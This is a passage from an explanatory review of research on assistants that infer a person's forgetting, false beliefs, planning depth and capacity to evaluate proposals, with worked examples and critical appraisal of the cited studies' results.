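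5. It multiplies the outer particle's weight by the weighted average of these probabilities over its inner particles, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

For example, suppose a person sees an object, goes through two rounds of forgetting, and then turns back to look again. The filter has two candidate rates, 0.2 and 0.7, which start out equally likely and have 100 inner particles each. About 64 of the memories under the rate of 0.2 still contain the object, compared with about 9 under the rate of 0.7. Say that a person who remembers the object turns back with probability 0.05, and one who has forgotten it turns back with probability 0.8. The probability of turning back is then

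0.64 × 0.05 + 0.36 × 0.8 = 0.32 for θ = 0.2

0.09 × 0.05 + 0.91 × 0.8 = 0.73 for θ = 0.7

The probability of the higher rate rises from 50% to 70%. Even if the lower rate is the true one, the probability that the person has forgotten the object rises from 36% to 90%. The assistant can therefore be fairly sure that a reminder would help now, though it is still unsure how forgetful the person is in general.

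The computation needed for exact inference grows as |S|ᵗ × t!, where |S| is the number of states and t is the number of steps. For the filter, it grows as the number of outer particles × the number of inner particles per outer particle × t × |S|. With 20 states, 10 steps, 11 forgetting rates (outer particles) and 100 memories for each rate (inner particles), these expressions come to about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ for exact inference and 220,000 for the filter. Each update still gets slower as the history gets longer, because the filter reprocesses the whole remembered history.

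### Forgetful users in a maze

Zhu and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users. The task was a T-maze, a classic test of working memory, which they built as a small grid on a computer. The user starts in a hallway and sees only the 3-by-3 block of cells around them. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and the same object marks one of the two ends at the top. The user has to reach that end, for a reward of

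1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed)

A quick success is worth almost 1, one at the last moment is worth 0.1, and the wrong end is worth nothing.

At every step, each stored sighting of the object has probability θ of changing to a default value, which in effect erases it. The experiments therefore covered forgetting but not false memories, although the general model allows both. At θ = 0.4, a single sighting has a 22% chance (0.6³) of surviving three rounds of forgetting. If the user looks at the object on three steps in a row, there is a 37% chance that at least one sighting remains after the latest one has gone through three rounds.

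The simulated users learned to adapt their behavior to their memory. With a perfect memory, they took one step down to see the object and went straight to the correct end. At θ = 0.4 they stayed to see the object more times, and at θ = 0.7 they went back to check after forgetting what they had seen. At θ = 1 they skipped the room and guessed, since looking would have taken time and they would have forgotten what they saw.

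To test the inference, Zhu and colleagues drew each user's true forgetting rate from 11 values between 0 and 1, in increments of 0.1. The filter started with equal probabilities for these values and updated them over 100 steps, which covered several trips through the maze. Across all the rates and five random seeds, the final posterior mean differed from the true rate by 0.0087 on average. The error had fallen by 90% after 45 steps and by 95% after 78, compared with its value after the first step. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three trips.

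Some rates were hard to tell apart. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, the filter narrowed the possibilities to 0.4 and 0.6. These two rates can lead to similar actions, so the filter needed more observations to settle on 0.4.

Zhu and colleagues also varied how randomly the users acted, and report that the estimate was slower and less accurate in the condition they call the noisiest. It isn't clear that this condition was the noisiest. They write in the appendix that a higher value of the setting makes actions more random, but under the choice rule in the main text, a higher value would make them less random.

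The test was also much easier than real assistance would be. The true forgetting rate was always one of the filter's 11 candidates, and the filter used the same policies that generated the users' behaviour. The assistant knew how the maze worked, what the user was trying to do, and the form of the forgetting process, so it had to infer only the forgetting rate and the contents of the user's memory. Zhu and colleagues list the known environment as a limitation and say that their simple form of memory decay probably cannot capture realistic users. A person who forgets mainly when interrupted, or who writes things down, would not match any of the filter's particles.

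### Reminding or advising

Zhu and colleagues then built an assistant that helps users through the maze. It knows which end is correct, and at each step it can stay silent, remind the user of something important they saw earlier (a memory hint) or tell them the best next move (an action hint). The assistant's reward is the user's reward minus a penalty for each hint, which is small for memory hints and larger for action hints.

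The simulated users always believe a memory hint, which restores the lost observation. They follow an action hint only if they are unsure enough about what to do. The measure of this uncertainty is the entropy of their own choice:

entropy = −[the sum of p(*a*) × log p(*a*) over all actions *a*]

A user who is equally likely to go left or right has an entropy of 0.69, and one who is 95% likely to go left has an entropy of 0.20. With a threshold of 0.5, the first user would follow an action hint and the second would ignore it, even if going left were wrong. De Peuter and Kaski's users instead compared the value of the advice with the value of their own idea.

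These rules largely determine what each hint can achieve. Unlike an action hint, a memory hint can correct someone who is sure of a wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues based the rules on intuitions about how people respond to help and did not test them. A real person might dispute a reminder that contradicts what they remember.

The assistant learned by trial and error which kind of hint to give, and when. Fixed rules supplied the content, which was either the best move for someone who knows the whole maze or an observation from a list that met criteria set in advance. The hints it gave depended on the user's forgetting rate:

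| Forgetting rate | Help the assistant learned to give |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | Rarely any |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | Many more memory hints and action hints, with memory hints often just before the user had to choose an end |
| 0.9 to 1 | More action hints at critical moments |

Reminders are of little use to very forgetful users, because at θ = 0.9 a restored memory has only a 10% chance of surviving the next round of forgetting. For a user with θ = 1, the assistant gave only an action hint, on the last step.

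The hints that Zhu and colleagues report show that the assistant can adapt its help to a person's memory. It is unclear how much this improves the result, because they don't report how much more often users succeeded with the assistant's help or compare it with an assistant that treats all users alike.

The assistant also assumes that the forgetting rate never changes, although people get tired and distracted. A contribution to the Society for Mathematical Psychology's *Deep Learning for Computational Cognitive Modeling* (2026) presents software that lets the parameters of a cognitive model drift or jump over time. When its developers applied it to a standard model of quick decisions, important parameters often varied substantially and systematically. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar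 idea to drivers who take back control from an automated system. Their method estimates the driver's cognitive state in real time, adjusts the user model to match, and uses the model's predictions to flag unsafe takeovers.

### Why cognitive models are slow

The filter was fast partly because Zhu and colleagues had already done the slow step of computing 11 policies, one for each forgetting rate. Computing every policy in advance becomes impractical as the number of limits grows. Four limits with 11 possible values each would require 14,641 policies.

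Many user models also have no formula for the probability of an action and can only simulate behaviour. Researchers have therefore often used approximate Bayesian computation, which simulates users with many parameter values and keeps the values whose behaviour looks most like the real person's. Moon, Oulasvirta and Lee (2023), in *Amortized Inference with User Simulations*, review how long this takes. An early attempt to fit a model of how people search menus took days of computation. Training a single policy that works for many parameter values cut this kind of fitting to one or two hours. A later study of how people switch between tasks still needed 1.5 hours for each of its 211 participants, or about 13 days if run one after another.

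An assistant can't take an hour and a half to infer whether someone needs a reminder. Moon and colleagues use amortised inference, which moves nearly all the computation to a training phase before anyone uses the assistant. They simulate users with many different parameter values and train a neural network to infer the parameters from the simulated behaviour. Training takes one or two days, and the network can then produce a posterior for a new person in tens of milliseconds. If the older method takes 1.5 hours per person, two days of training save time overall once there are more than 32 people.

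The network has to output probabilities, because different limits can produce the same behaviour. It is usually trained to minimise the average penalty −log q(θ | behaviour), where q is the probability the network gives to the true parameter value θ. Suppose some behaviour comes equally often from users with θ = 0.4 and θ = 0.6. If the network gives each value 50%, its average penalty is 0.69. If it gives one value 90% and the other 10%, the average penalty rises to 1.20. Training therefore moves the network towards giving each value 50%.

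### From simulated users to real people

Moon and colleagues trained their networks entirely on simulated behaviour, then applied them to recordings of real people. They fitted a model of menu search to 18 people, a model of pointing and clicking to 20, and a model of touchscreen typing to 1,057. The menu-search model includes parameters for memory recall. The results show that amortised inference can handle large amounts of human data, but nobody in these studies received help based on the inferred parameters, so it is still unknown whether they would help an assistant.

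A neural network, called a surrogate, can also replace the user model itself. It predicts a person's next action directly, so the assistant does not have to solve a new decision problem for every kind of person it considers. If the surrogate is differentiable, a computer can calculate how a small change in the assumed parameters would change the prediction, then adjust them step by step to fit the person better instead of trying values at random. Using a cognitive model of menu search during an interaction used to require hours of computation. Differentiable surrogates are fast enough for live use and model behaviour about as well as the slower simulation-based methods.

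Moon, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested live help with real people. They trained a network only on simulated pointing movements and used it to infer which target a person was trying to select in a difficult 3D scene. The inference took 5 to 10 milliseconds, and the help reduced selection errors by 71% and completion time by 35%. On data from seven users, the network was as accurate as methods trained on human data. But it inferred where people were pointing, so these results are little evidence of whether simulated forgetting resembles real forgetting.

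Liao, Belo and colleagues (2025) also trained their method on synthetic data, to learn how to adjust an interface efficiently. They evaluated it on a mid-air keyboard for virtual reality.

Researchers who train a network in advance normally need a new one whenever they change the user model, which is a drawback while they are still developing it. *CogFormer* (2026) addresses this by training one network on many versions of a model. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (Huang, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to more than 14.6 billion versions of three types of decision model. The versions differ in which parameters the researcher fixes or estimates, and in which features of the experiment affect those parameters. Training the network took about a day on a single graphics processor.

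This flexibility made the estimates slightly less accurate. For one of the three types, the normalised error was 0.054, compared with 0.046 for networks that each handle a single version. Huang and colleagues also applied the network to real data from three experiments, with 72, 149 and 12 people. It reproduced the overall patterns in choices and response times, but some of the predicted times were inaccurate. They point out that getting a posterior from a model doesn't show that the model's assumptions are right. Their models describe single decisions, such as judging whether a statement is true, so they don't yet cover a forgetful person working through a longer task.

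### Which tasks reveal a person's memory

*Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this problem. Its simulated users explore a tree of possible paths by clicking on points to reveal their values, with a small penalty for each click, and then choose a path. Memory works differently here than in the T-maze. Each user remembers only the last two or the last five revealed values, depending on their capacity. Users also differ in whether they plan one, two or three steps ahead, giving six combinations of memory and planning.

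Exact inference identified the right combination 17% of the time when the tree had two levels, no better than guessing, and 88% of the time when it had five. If a person does only easy tasks, an assistant may therefore be unable to infer anything about their memory, however long it observes them.

Dubey and colleagues also trained a neural network to approximate the exact posterior. In the five-level tree, it identified the right combination of memory capacity and number of steps planned ahead only 46% of the time. It got memory capacity right 87% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and the number of steps right 53% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. The network was much better at identifying the most informative tree, and it picked the same one as the exact method.

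*Amortised Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation for User Models of Pointing* (2023) trains a program both to choose informative pointing tasks and to estimate the user's parameters. Training took 3 to 9 hours on a laptop, after which the program needed only four observations and a few milliseconds for each simulated user. An assistant has less freedom to choose tasks, because the person usually chooses them.

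## Inferring what a person believes and how far they plan

The simulated users in the T-maze knew how the maze worked, so only their memory could mislead them. Zhu and colleagues discuss that work alongside research that explains odd behaviour by mistaken beliefs about the world or by limits on how much people think before acting. For example, someone with an excellent memory may still walk to a restaurant that closed last week because they don't know it closed.

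### False beliefs and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) was an early attempt to infer such mistakes along with a person's goals. The user walks around a small map looking for somewhere to eat. The program applies Bayes' rule to the observed walk to jointly infer how much the user likes each restaurant, which ones they believe are open, how noisily they choose, how steeply they discount later rewards, and whether they foresee their own changes of mind.

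The discounting is hyperbolic, which means that a reward with utility U after a delay d is worth

U / (1 + k × d)

to the person now. With k = 1 and the delay in days, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55, so the person prefers $100 today. But they prefer $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44 now) to $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23). When day 30 arrives, they change their mind and take the $100. Evans and colleagues call a planner who fails to foresee this "naive" and one who foresees it "sophisticated".

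In one example, Alice sets out on the shortest route to a vegetarian café, comes to a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. Another branch of the same shop is closer to her starting point, so her route is inefficient whichever food she prefers.

An example with invented numbers shows how a naive planner ends up on this route. Suppose the café is worth 10 to Alice, a doughnut is worth 6, and k = 1. The café is 11 steps away, and the doughnut shop on the way is 9 steps away. The shop's other branch is 8 steps away in a different direction. At the start, the café is worth 10/12 = 0.83 to her and a doughnut from the nearer branch is worth 6/9 = 0.67, so she heads for the café. When she is one step from the doughnut shop, the café is still 3 steps away. The doughnut is now worth 6/2 = 3 and the café 10/4 = 2.5, so she goes into the doughnut shop.

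An observer can work backward from Alice's route to how much she values each place. If a doughnut is worth 6, the café must be worth more than 8, because otherwise she would have gone to the nearer branch. It must also be worth less than 12, because otherwise she would have walked on. Using a model without discounting, the observer could only explain her route as careless.

A second walker, Beth, takes a longer way to the café, perhaps because she knows that the doughnut shop would tempt her. But if her route also leads to a noodle shop that is closed, she may have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open. The more confident the observer is that Beth thought the noodle shop was open, the more her route counts as evidence that she likes noodles. If she knew it was closed, her route is no evidence about whether she likes them.

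Evans and colleagues compared the model's conclusions about the walkers with those of human observers. In one experiment, 31 people explained a walk like Alice's and 40 explained one like Beth's, without knowing what the walker believed. In both cases, the model's three highest-rated explanations were also the three that people gave most often. Explanations based on false beliefs or simple preferences ranked above those based on temptation.

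In another experiment, 50 people saw a walker choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the participants thought so too. The 95% interval for the participants' figure runs from 47% to 61%, so they may have been evenly split. Agreement with onlookers is also a weak test of the model, because onlookers can be wrong about what someone wants. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority.

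They also had to specify by hand what the user might want or believe. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) automates much of this by using a language model to propose possible explanations and estimate how likely each action would be under each of them. In one test, which again uses restaurants, an agent walks through the same rooms to a Chinese restaurant in two versions of the story, one with every restaurant open and one with the Japanese restaurant closed. In the second version, the agent may have wanted Japanese food but found that restaurant closed.

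*AutoToM* (2025) automates the choice of which beliefs, goals and observations the user model should contain. This saves work, but it relies on a language model's estimates of how people act, which could also be wrong.

In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025), people were again the observers. They saw 18 scenarios in which a player looked for keys hidden in boxes, often with a false belief about where a key was, and then assessed statements about what the player believed. All the statements were plausible, because the experiment was designed to show what people look for in an explanation besides truth.

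### Doing what the user meant

People can also be wrong about what their own actions do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, inferred this kind of belief and used it to help real people play a video game. Their method has three steps:

1. The user attempts several tasks whose goals the system already knows, such as flying to a marked spot.
2. The system looks for the dynamics, or rules for how actions change the state, under which the user's actions would have been close to optimal.
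3. When the user works on a task with an unknown goal, the system predicts the state that each action was meant to reach. It then performs whichever action will actually lead there, or as close as possible.

For example, if someone presses a key that they think moves them left but actually moves them down, the system moves them left. This doesn't require knowing where they are ultimately going.

In the second step, the value of action *a* in state *s* depends on where the user thinks it will lead:

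Q(*s*, *a*) = the average of [R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γ × V(*s′*)] over the next states *s′* that the user expects

R is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and V(*s′*) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(*s′*, *a′*)) over all actions *a′*. The user follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. Since R is given in the training tasks, the system can adjust the believed dynamics to make the user's actions as probable as possible.

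One training task is not enough to learn what a user believes each key does. If the user always flies to the same spot, the system can explain everything they do by assuming they think every key moves them towards it. Adding tasks with different goals rules this out. The method could in principle work without being told the goals of the training tasks, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually made the beliefs too hard to learn. In a simulation, another method that inferred goals and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than theirs.

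Another simulated user had to steer a dot to a target. This user thought the keys set the dot's speed, when they set its acceleration, so the dot kept overshooting. The system correctly inferred the mistake, and with its help the dot mostly went straight to the target.

Twelve real people also tested the method by playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, and Reddy and colleagues varied the order so that practice wouldn't favour either condition. Without help, people played as though gravity were weaker than it was. The dynamics that best explained their play were slower than the game's real dynamics.

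With help, participants landed successfully more often and crashed less often, and both differences were significant. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. They also made 84 actions a minute instead of 18, which helped them keep the spacecraft stable.

The system helped each participant using dynamics it had learned from the unassisted play of earlier participants, so the help wasn't tailored to the individual. Reddy and colleagues then checked that each participant's own play led to the same result. The experiment therefore shows that a system can correct a mistake beginners share, but not that it can tell apart people with different beliefs.

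It is also unclear whether the players believed the game was slower than it was. They may have known its speed but been unable to react in time. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that people who know the real dynamics plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. Their system could help in either case, but explaining the game's physics would help only the players who had misunderstood them.

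The method also assumes that the user's beliefs stay the same, which is more plausible for someone who has practised than for a beginner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies people who are still improving. It proves that some methods can infer their preferences with guaranteed accuracy, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

An assistant can also wait to help until a person's false belief causes a problem. In *MindHelper* (2026), a person named David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot stays silent until his mistake keeps him from finding the apple, then takes it out of the refrigerator and gives it to him. Waiting avoids needless interruptions, but it would be a bad policy where the first mistake can't be undone.

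### Thinking less and choosing noisily

Someone with accurate beliefs can still choose badly by not planning far enough ahead. The Boltzmann rule treats this as noise, but short-sighted people make different mistakes from people who choose noisily.

Suppose a person chooses between two doors. The left door gives 2 points now and 1 point later. The right door gives 1 point now, followed by a second choice between 5 points and 2. The best plan is to go right and take the 5, for a total of 6, whereas going left gives only 3. A wrong choice at either stage therefore loses the person 3 points.

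A short-sighted person who compares only the immediate points always goes left. If they start at the second choice instead, they always take the 5. A noisy person sees the whole plan but follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 0.5, so at each stage they choose wrongly with probability 1 / (1 + e^1.5), or 18%.

| Situation | Short-sighted person chooses wrongly | Noisy person chooses wrongly |
|---|---|---|
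| First choice | 100% | 18% |
| Second choice | 0% | 18% |
| First choice, all points doubled | 100% | 5% |
| First choice, with a sign that the right door leads to 5 points | 0% | 18% |

The two people need different help. A sign corrects the short-sighted person but does nothing for the noisy one, who already knew about the 5 points. Raising the stakes helps only the noisy person. If an observer saw the short-sighted person make equal numbers of first and second choices and fitted the Boltzmann rule to them, the observer would get β = 0 and conclude that this person chooses at random, although their choices are completely predictable.

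### Inferring how long someone thinks

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) treats how much a person thinks as an unknown, to be inferred together with their goals. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas point out that under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of an action depends on its value but not on how hard that value is to work out. The rule therefore cannot explain why someone goes to their favourite place when the route is obvious but settles for another place when the route is just as long but harder to find.

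In their model, a person runs a search algorithm and stops after using up a budget *b*. The probability of an action is

p(*a*) = the sum over budgets *b* of p(*b* | this person) × p(*a* | goals, search stopped at *b*)

Running a separate search for every possible budget would be slow. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using algorithms that can give an answer whenever they stop. A search 20 moves deep first passes through depths 1 to 19, so the program can record what the person would choose at each depth. Considering all 20 budgets therefore takes about as long as considering only the largest.

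They tested the model on three tasks:

- **Mazes.** Simulated agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves headed for one of five exits. The program had to predict their next moves.
- **A colour game.** A speaker described one of three colours so that a partner could pick it out. If two of the colours are purple, for example, it may be clearer to call one of them "blue". The budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other person would use or understand the words. The data came from 46,994 rounds between real people, and the program had to identify the colour from the description.
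- **Chess.** The budget was the number of positions that a player considered. The program had to predict the next moves of real players.

The alternative in the first two tasks was a Boltzmann model that inferred how noisy people's choices were. In chess, it was a search model that inferred how much players relied on their first impressions of a move.

| Task | Accuracy with inferred budgets | Accuracy of the alternative |
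|---|---|---|
| Mazes (simulated agents) | 44% | 20% |
| Colour game, grouped by skill | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Colour game, grouped by difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Chess, grouped by player's rating | 44.17% | 43.77% |
| Chess, grouped by time limit | 44.15% | 43.61% |

The large advantage in the mazes is unsurprising, because the agents followed the same model the program used to interpret them. With real people, the difference was less than one percentage point, and in one comparison the Boltzmann model did better.

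The inferred budgets are more interesting than the accuracy, because they varied as one would expect if they measured thinking. In the colour game, the weakest players seemed to use words literally, while stronger players sometimes considered how their partner would understand them. When Jacob and colleagues grouped the rounds by difficulty, this extra reasoning appeared only in the hardest ones. In chess, the budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed.

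Differences in how well players judge positions could also explain the chess result. Jacob and colleagues trained one model to evaluate positions and used it for all players. If a strong player searches no further than a weak one but judges positions better, their method could still assign the strong player a larger budget. The effect of time limits is harder to explain this way, unless better players also chose slower games.

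These budgets describe groups, whereas other chess models are fitted to individual players. Jacob and colleagues suggest that an assistant could use a budget to give a well-placed hint, such as which way to turn at the start of a maze, but they didn't test this.

### Recognising the goal behind a failed plan

A person who plans only a few steps ahead can make a mistake that nobody can undo, such as leaving the house without the keys. An assistant then has to recognise a goal that the person can no longer reach alone.

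*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models someone who makes part of a plan, carries it out and then plans again from wherever they are. The amount of planning varies randomly each time. The observer uses a particle filter in which each particle is a possible goal with a partial plan for reaching it. The filter extends a plan only when the person reaches the end of it or something unexpected happens, so it doesn't have to compute a complete plan for every possible goal in advance.

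*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added two more kinds of mistake. People can briefly confuse their goal with a similar one, such as spelling "paer" instead of "pear" with lettered blocks. They can also slip while carrying out a good plan, such as by dropping a block in the wrong place.

One of their examples shows why this matters. A player wants a red gem behind two locked doors, and each key works only once. The player uses a key on the first door without collecting the others they need, and gets stuck at the second. Under the Boltzmann rule, someone who wanted the red gem would be very unlikely to do this, because a complete plan would show that it puts the gem out of reach. When the first door opens, a model based on that rule therefore lowers the probability that the player wants the red gem and raises the probability that they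 want the yellow gem, the only one they can reach without a key. An assistant that relied on this model might bring the player the yellow gem when they needed another key.

Human observers did not make this mistake. Alanqary and colleagues showed people 16 animations of this kind of puzzle and analysed the answers of 18 participants. As soon as the first door opened in this example, the participants recognised that the player wanted the red gem, and so did the model with limited planning. Across all the animations, this model's estimates correlated at 0.87 with the average human judgement. When the only mistakes were slips, however, models without limited planning matched people's judgements slightly better. Alanqary and colleagues also analysed answers from 27 people in a second experiment, which used the lettered blocks. They designed the players' mistakes in both experiments, so the results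 show how people interpret failed plans, not how often people make them.

### Planning depth in real people

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong et al., 2026) infers how far ahead real people plan, using recordings of 52 people who steered a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people plan all the way to the end of a task. The paper instead lets planning depth vary with the situation, since someone may look further ahead on an empty road than in front of an approaching car.

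Their program learns one utility function and four policies for acting on it, each with a different planning depth. On the highway, the depths ranged from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. Each policy adds up the rewards within its planning period and uses a learned estimate for later rewards. A second program then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation.

The table shows how often each method's top prediction matched what people did in situations that it had not seen during training.

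| Method | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| A mixture of depths that stays fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| A mixture of depths that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying people's actions without inferring goals | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting planning depth vary with the situation improved predictions in both tasks. But direct copying predicted people's actions even better, so the reason to infer planning depth has to be how an assistant can use the estimate.

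The better model of people's planning also made little difference to the inferences about what they wanted. The inferred utilities had an average correlation of about 0.75 with those from standard IRL in the crossing task and 0.86 in the highway task. Repeated runs of the same method agreed only slightly better in the crossing task and about equally well in the highway task. In these tasks, then, the better model mainly improved predictions of people's actions.

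Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred depths with questionnaire answers. More anxious people showed less variation in depth, but this link was no longer statistically significant after accounting for how well they played. On the highway, more impulsive people changed their depth more when there was a car ahead, and this link stayed significant after the same adjustment. However, the measure of that change differed considerably between training runs on the same data, so it is a poor basis for judging an individual. Kim and colleagues did not use the inferred depths to help anyone. They suggest checking the measure by testing whether the same person's inferred depth changes under time pressure.

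## Inferring which proposals a person can evaluate

Someone who plans only a few steps ahead may also struggle to judge a suggestion that would change many things at once. For example, a programmer might reject a refactor (a reorganisation of their code) because it would take too long to check. An assistant that infers only preferences would conclude that the programmer likes the code as it is.

In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, Zhu and colleagues call the missing factor evaluability, meaning how easily a person can currently judge a given proposal. They built an assistant that accounts for evaluability, but tested it only on simulated users.

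### When a person accepts a proposal

Their user model gives the probability that the person accepts:

P(accept) = σ(κ × [ΔV − ρ × g(d)])

- ΔV is the value gain, or how much more the person wants the proposed version than the current one.
- d is the distance between the two versions, such as the number of edits.
- g turns distance into a burden of checking. It is zero when nothing changes and never falls as the distance grows. The main simulations use g(d) = d², so a change twice as large is four times as hard to check.
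- ρ (rho) sets how much this burden counts against a proposal for this particular person.
- κ (kappa) sets how closely the person's answers follow the balance in the square brackets.
- σ is the S-shaped function from the earlier model of advice, which turns a balance of zero into a probability of 50%.

The formula comes from a theory in which people have a low-effort default response and depart from it only as far as the benefit justifies the effort. The probability of a response is proportional to its default probability times exp(κ × its utility). If all responses have the same default probability, this is the Boltzmann choice rule. Zhu and colleagues assume that the default leans further towards rejection as the proposed change gets larger, citing research on people's attachment to the status quo and on mental load. De Peuter and Kaski's simulated users, by contrast, compared advice with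 their own idea equally well however large the proposed change was.

The person is more likely to accept than reject a proposal when ΔV is greater than ρ × g(d). Zhu and colleagues call the boundary, where the two are equal, the acceptance frontier. Suppose a small patch has a distance of 1 and a gain of 1, a refactor has a distance of 4 and a gain of 5, and κ is 1. A programmer with ρ = 0.5 accepts the patch 62% of the time and the refactor 5% of the time, so the average gain is 0.62 from proposing the patch and 0.24 from proposing the refactor. A programmer with ρ = 0.2 and the same preferences accepts the refactor 86% of the time, for an average gain of 4.3. The assistant therefore needs to know ρ to choose between the two proposals.

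### What a rejection reveals

Zhu and colleagues measure how much one answer reveals about ρ by its Fisher information, which is high when a small change in ρ would clearly change how likely each answer is. For a yes-or-no answer with acceptance probability p, it is

information = (rate at which p changes with ρ)² / [p × (1 − p)]

In this user model, p changes with ρ at the rate −κ × g(d) × p × (1 − p). Substituting this gives

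information = κ² × g(d)² × p × (1 − p)

The factor g(d)² grows with distance, because ρ hardly matters when there is little to check. The factor p × (1 − p) is largest when the person is equally likely to accept or reject, and shrinks towards zero as either response becomes nearly certain.

The paper's example uses g(d) = d², κ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, with a value gain equal to the distance.

| Distance | Value gain | Penalty for checking | Chance of acceptance | Information about ρ |
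|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0.06% | 0.3 |

The information peaks at a distance of about 3.03, where the person accepts 17% of the time. One answer at distance 3 gives as much information about ρ as three answers at distance 2, or about fifty at distance 1.

Zhu and colleagues prove that information always peaks where rejection is more likely than acceptance, as long as the burden of checking keeps rising and eventually outgrows the value gain. Information is higher at the acceptance frontier than at any shorter distance, because both of its factors, p × (1 − p) and g(d)², are larger there. It continues to rise just past the frontier, because g(d)² is still rising and p × (1 − p) has hardly fallen from its maximum at the frontier.

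Suppose the assistant initially believes ρ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.5. After a proposal at distance 1, a rejection raises the probability that ρ is 0.5 to only 55%, and an acceptance lowers it to 47%. At distance 3, a rejection raises it to 78% and an acceptance lowers it to 19%.

This calculation assumes that the assistant knows how much the person wants the change. If there is also a 50% chance that the change at distance 3 has no value to them, the same rejection raises the probability of the higher ρ to only 62%, and the probability that they did not want the change to 64%. The most informative distance also depends on ρ. It is about 5.9 for someone with ρ = 0.2, so the assistant cannot look up the best distance before it knows the person's ρ. Zhu and colleagues use the formula to show why an assistant should sometimes risk rejection, and they leave the choice of proposal to a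 planner.

### Planning with simulated users

Like De Peuter and Kaski's assistant, the planner looks two proposals ahead and accounts for what it would learn from the first answer. But it checks every pair of proposals and answers instead of sampling simulated futures. A rejection leaves the design unchanged, so the only loss is one of a limited number of turns.

In the branching-corridor task, the possible designs form a tree. Two shared steps lead from the start to a fork with four branches of four steps each, and the user wants to reach the end of one branch. The assistant has five turns and can propose any point in the tree. Each shared step is worth 0.75 to the user, each step along the branch the user wants adds 2, and each step along any other branch subtracts 3.

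The main comparison uses ρ = 0.3 and κ = 1. A jump straight to the right end gains 9.5 over a distance of 6, and the user would accept it 21% of the time. Two jumps of three steps each work better. The user would accept the first 69% of the time and the second 96% of the time.

The table gives averages over 200 runs, including those for a smaller task described below. Success means ending exactly where the user wanted to be.

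| Assistant | Corridor: success | Corridor: final value | Probe-commit: success | Probe-commit: final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random proposals | 9.5% | 3.51 | 42.5% | 3.50 |
| Highest expected value, ignoring the cost of checking | 0% | 1.29 | – | – |
| One step ahead, same ρ and κ for everyone | 20.0% | 1.90 | – | – |
| One step ahead, inferring ρ and κ | 21.5% | 2.84 | 55.0% | 4.53 |
| Two steps ahead, without planning for what answers will reveal | 76.5% | 7.60 | 55.5% | 4.54 |
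| Zhu and colleagues' full planner | 51.5% | 5.62 | 81.5% | 4.73 |
| Two steps ahead, knowing the user | 99.0% | 9.41 | 99.5% | 4.98 |

In the corridor, the two assistants that looked one step ahead kept proposing the far ends of branches, which users nearly always rejected. On average, these assistants left users worse off than random proposals did. Inferring ρ helped little, probably because a rejection could also mean that the assistant had picked the wrong branch. The full planner started with proposals at distance 4 and by its fourth turn had moved to about distance 2, where users accepted 66% of the time.

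But a simpler version of the planner did much better. It learns from each answer and looks two steps ahead, but it ignores what the next answer could teach it when it plans. Zhu and colleagues explain that proposals in the corridor produce informative answers anyway, so planning for them is partly redundant. That would explain a tie, but not a gap of 25 percentage points. The corridor results are therefore good evidence for looking ahead and for modelling the effort of checking, but they don't support planning to learn.

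The probe-commit task isolates planning to learn. The user wants one of two goals, and the assistant has only two turns. The right goal is worth 5 and the wrong one 4, so with ρ = 0.5, users accept the right goal 95% of the time and the wrong one 88% of the time, and an acceptance reveals little about which goal they want. Each goal also has a state halfway to it, called a probe, which is worth 1 if the goal is right and −3 if it is wrong. Users accept the right probe 62% of the time and the wrong one 3% of the time. If the assistant knew ρ and κ, an accepted probe would raise the probability of its goal from 50% to 96%, and a rejected one would lower it to 28%.

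The full planner proposed a probe first in every run. The other two planners that had to infer the user's goal never did, and they ended at the right goal about half the time, as they would by guessing. They also had almost no chance of recovering from a mistake, because the right goal is four steps from the wrong one and adds only 1 in value, and users accept such a proposal about once in a thousand times. Still, probing made users only slightly more satisfied, raising the average final value from 4.54 to 4.73, because the wrong goal was nearly as good as the right one.

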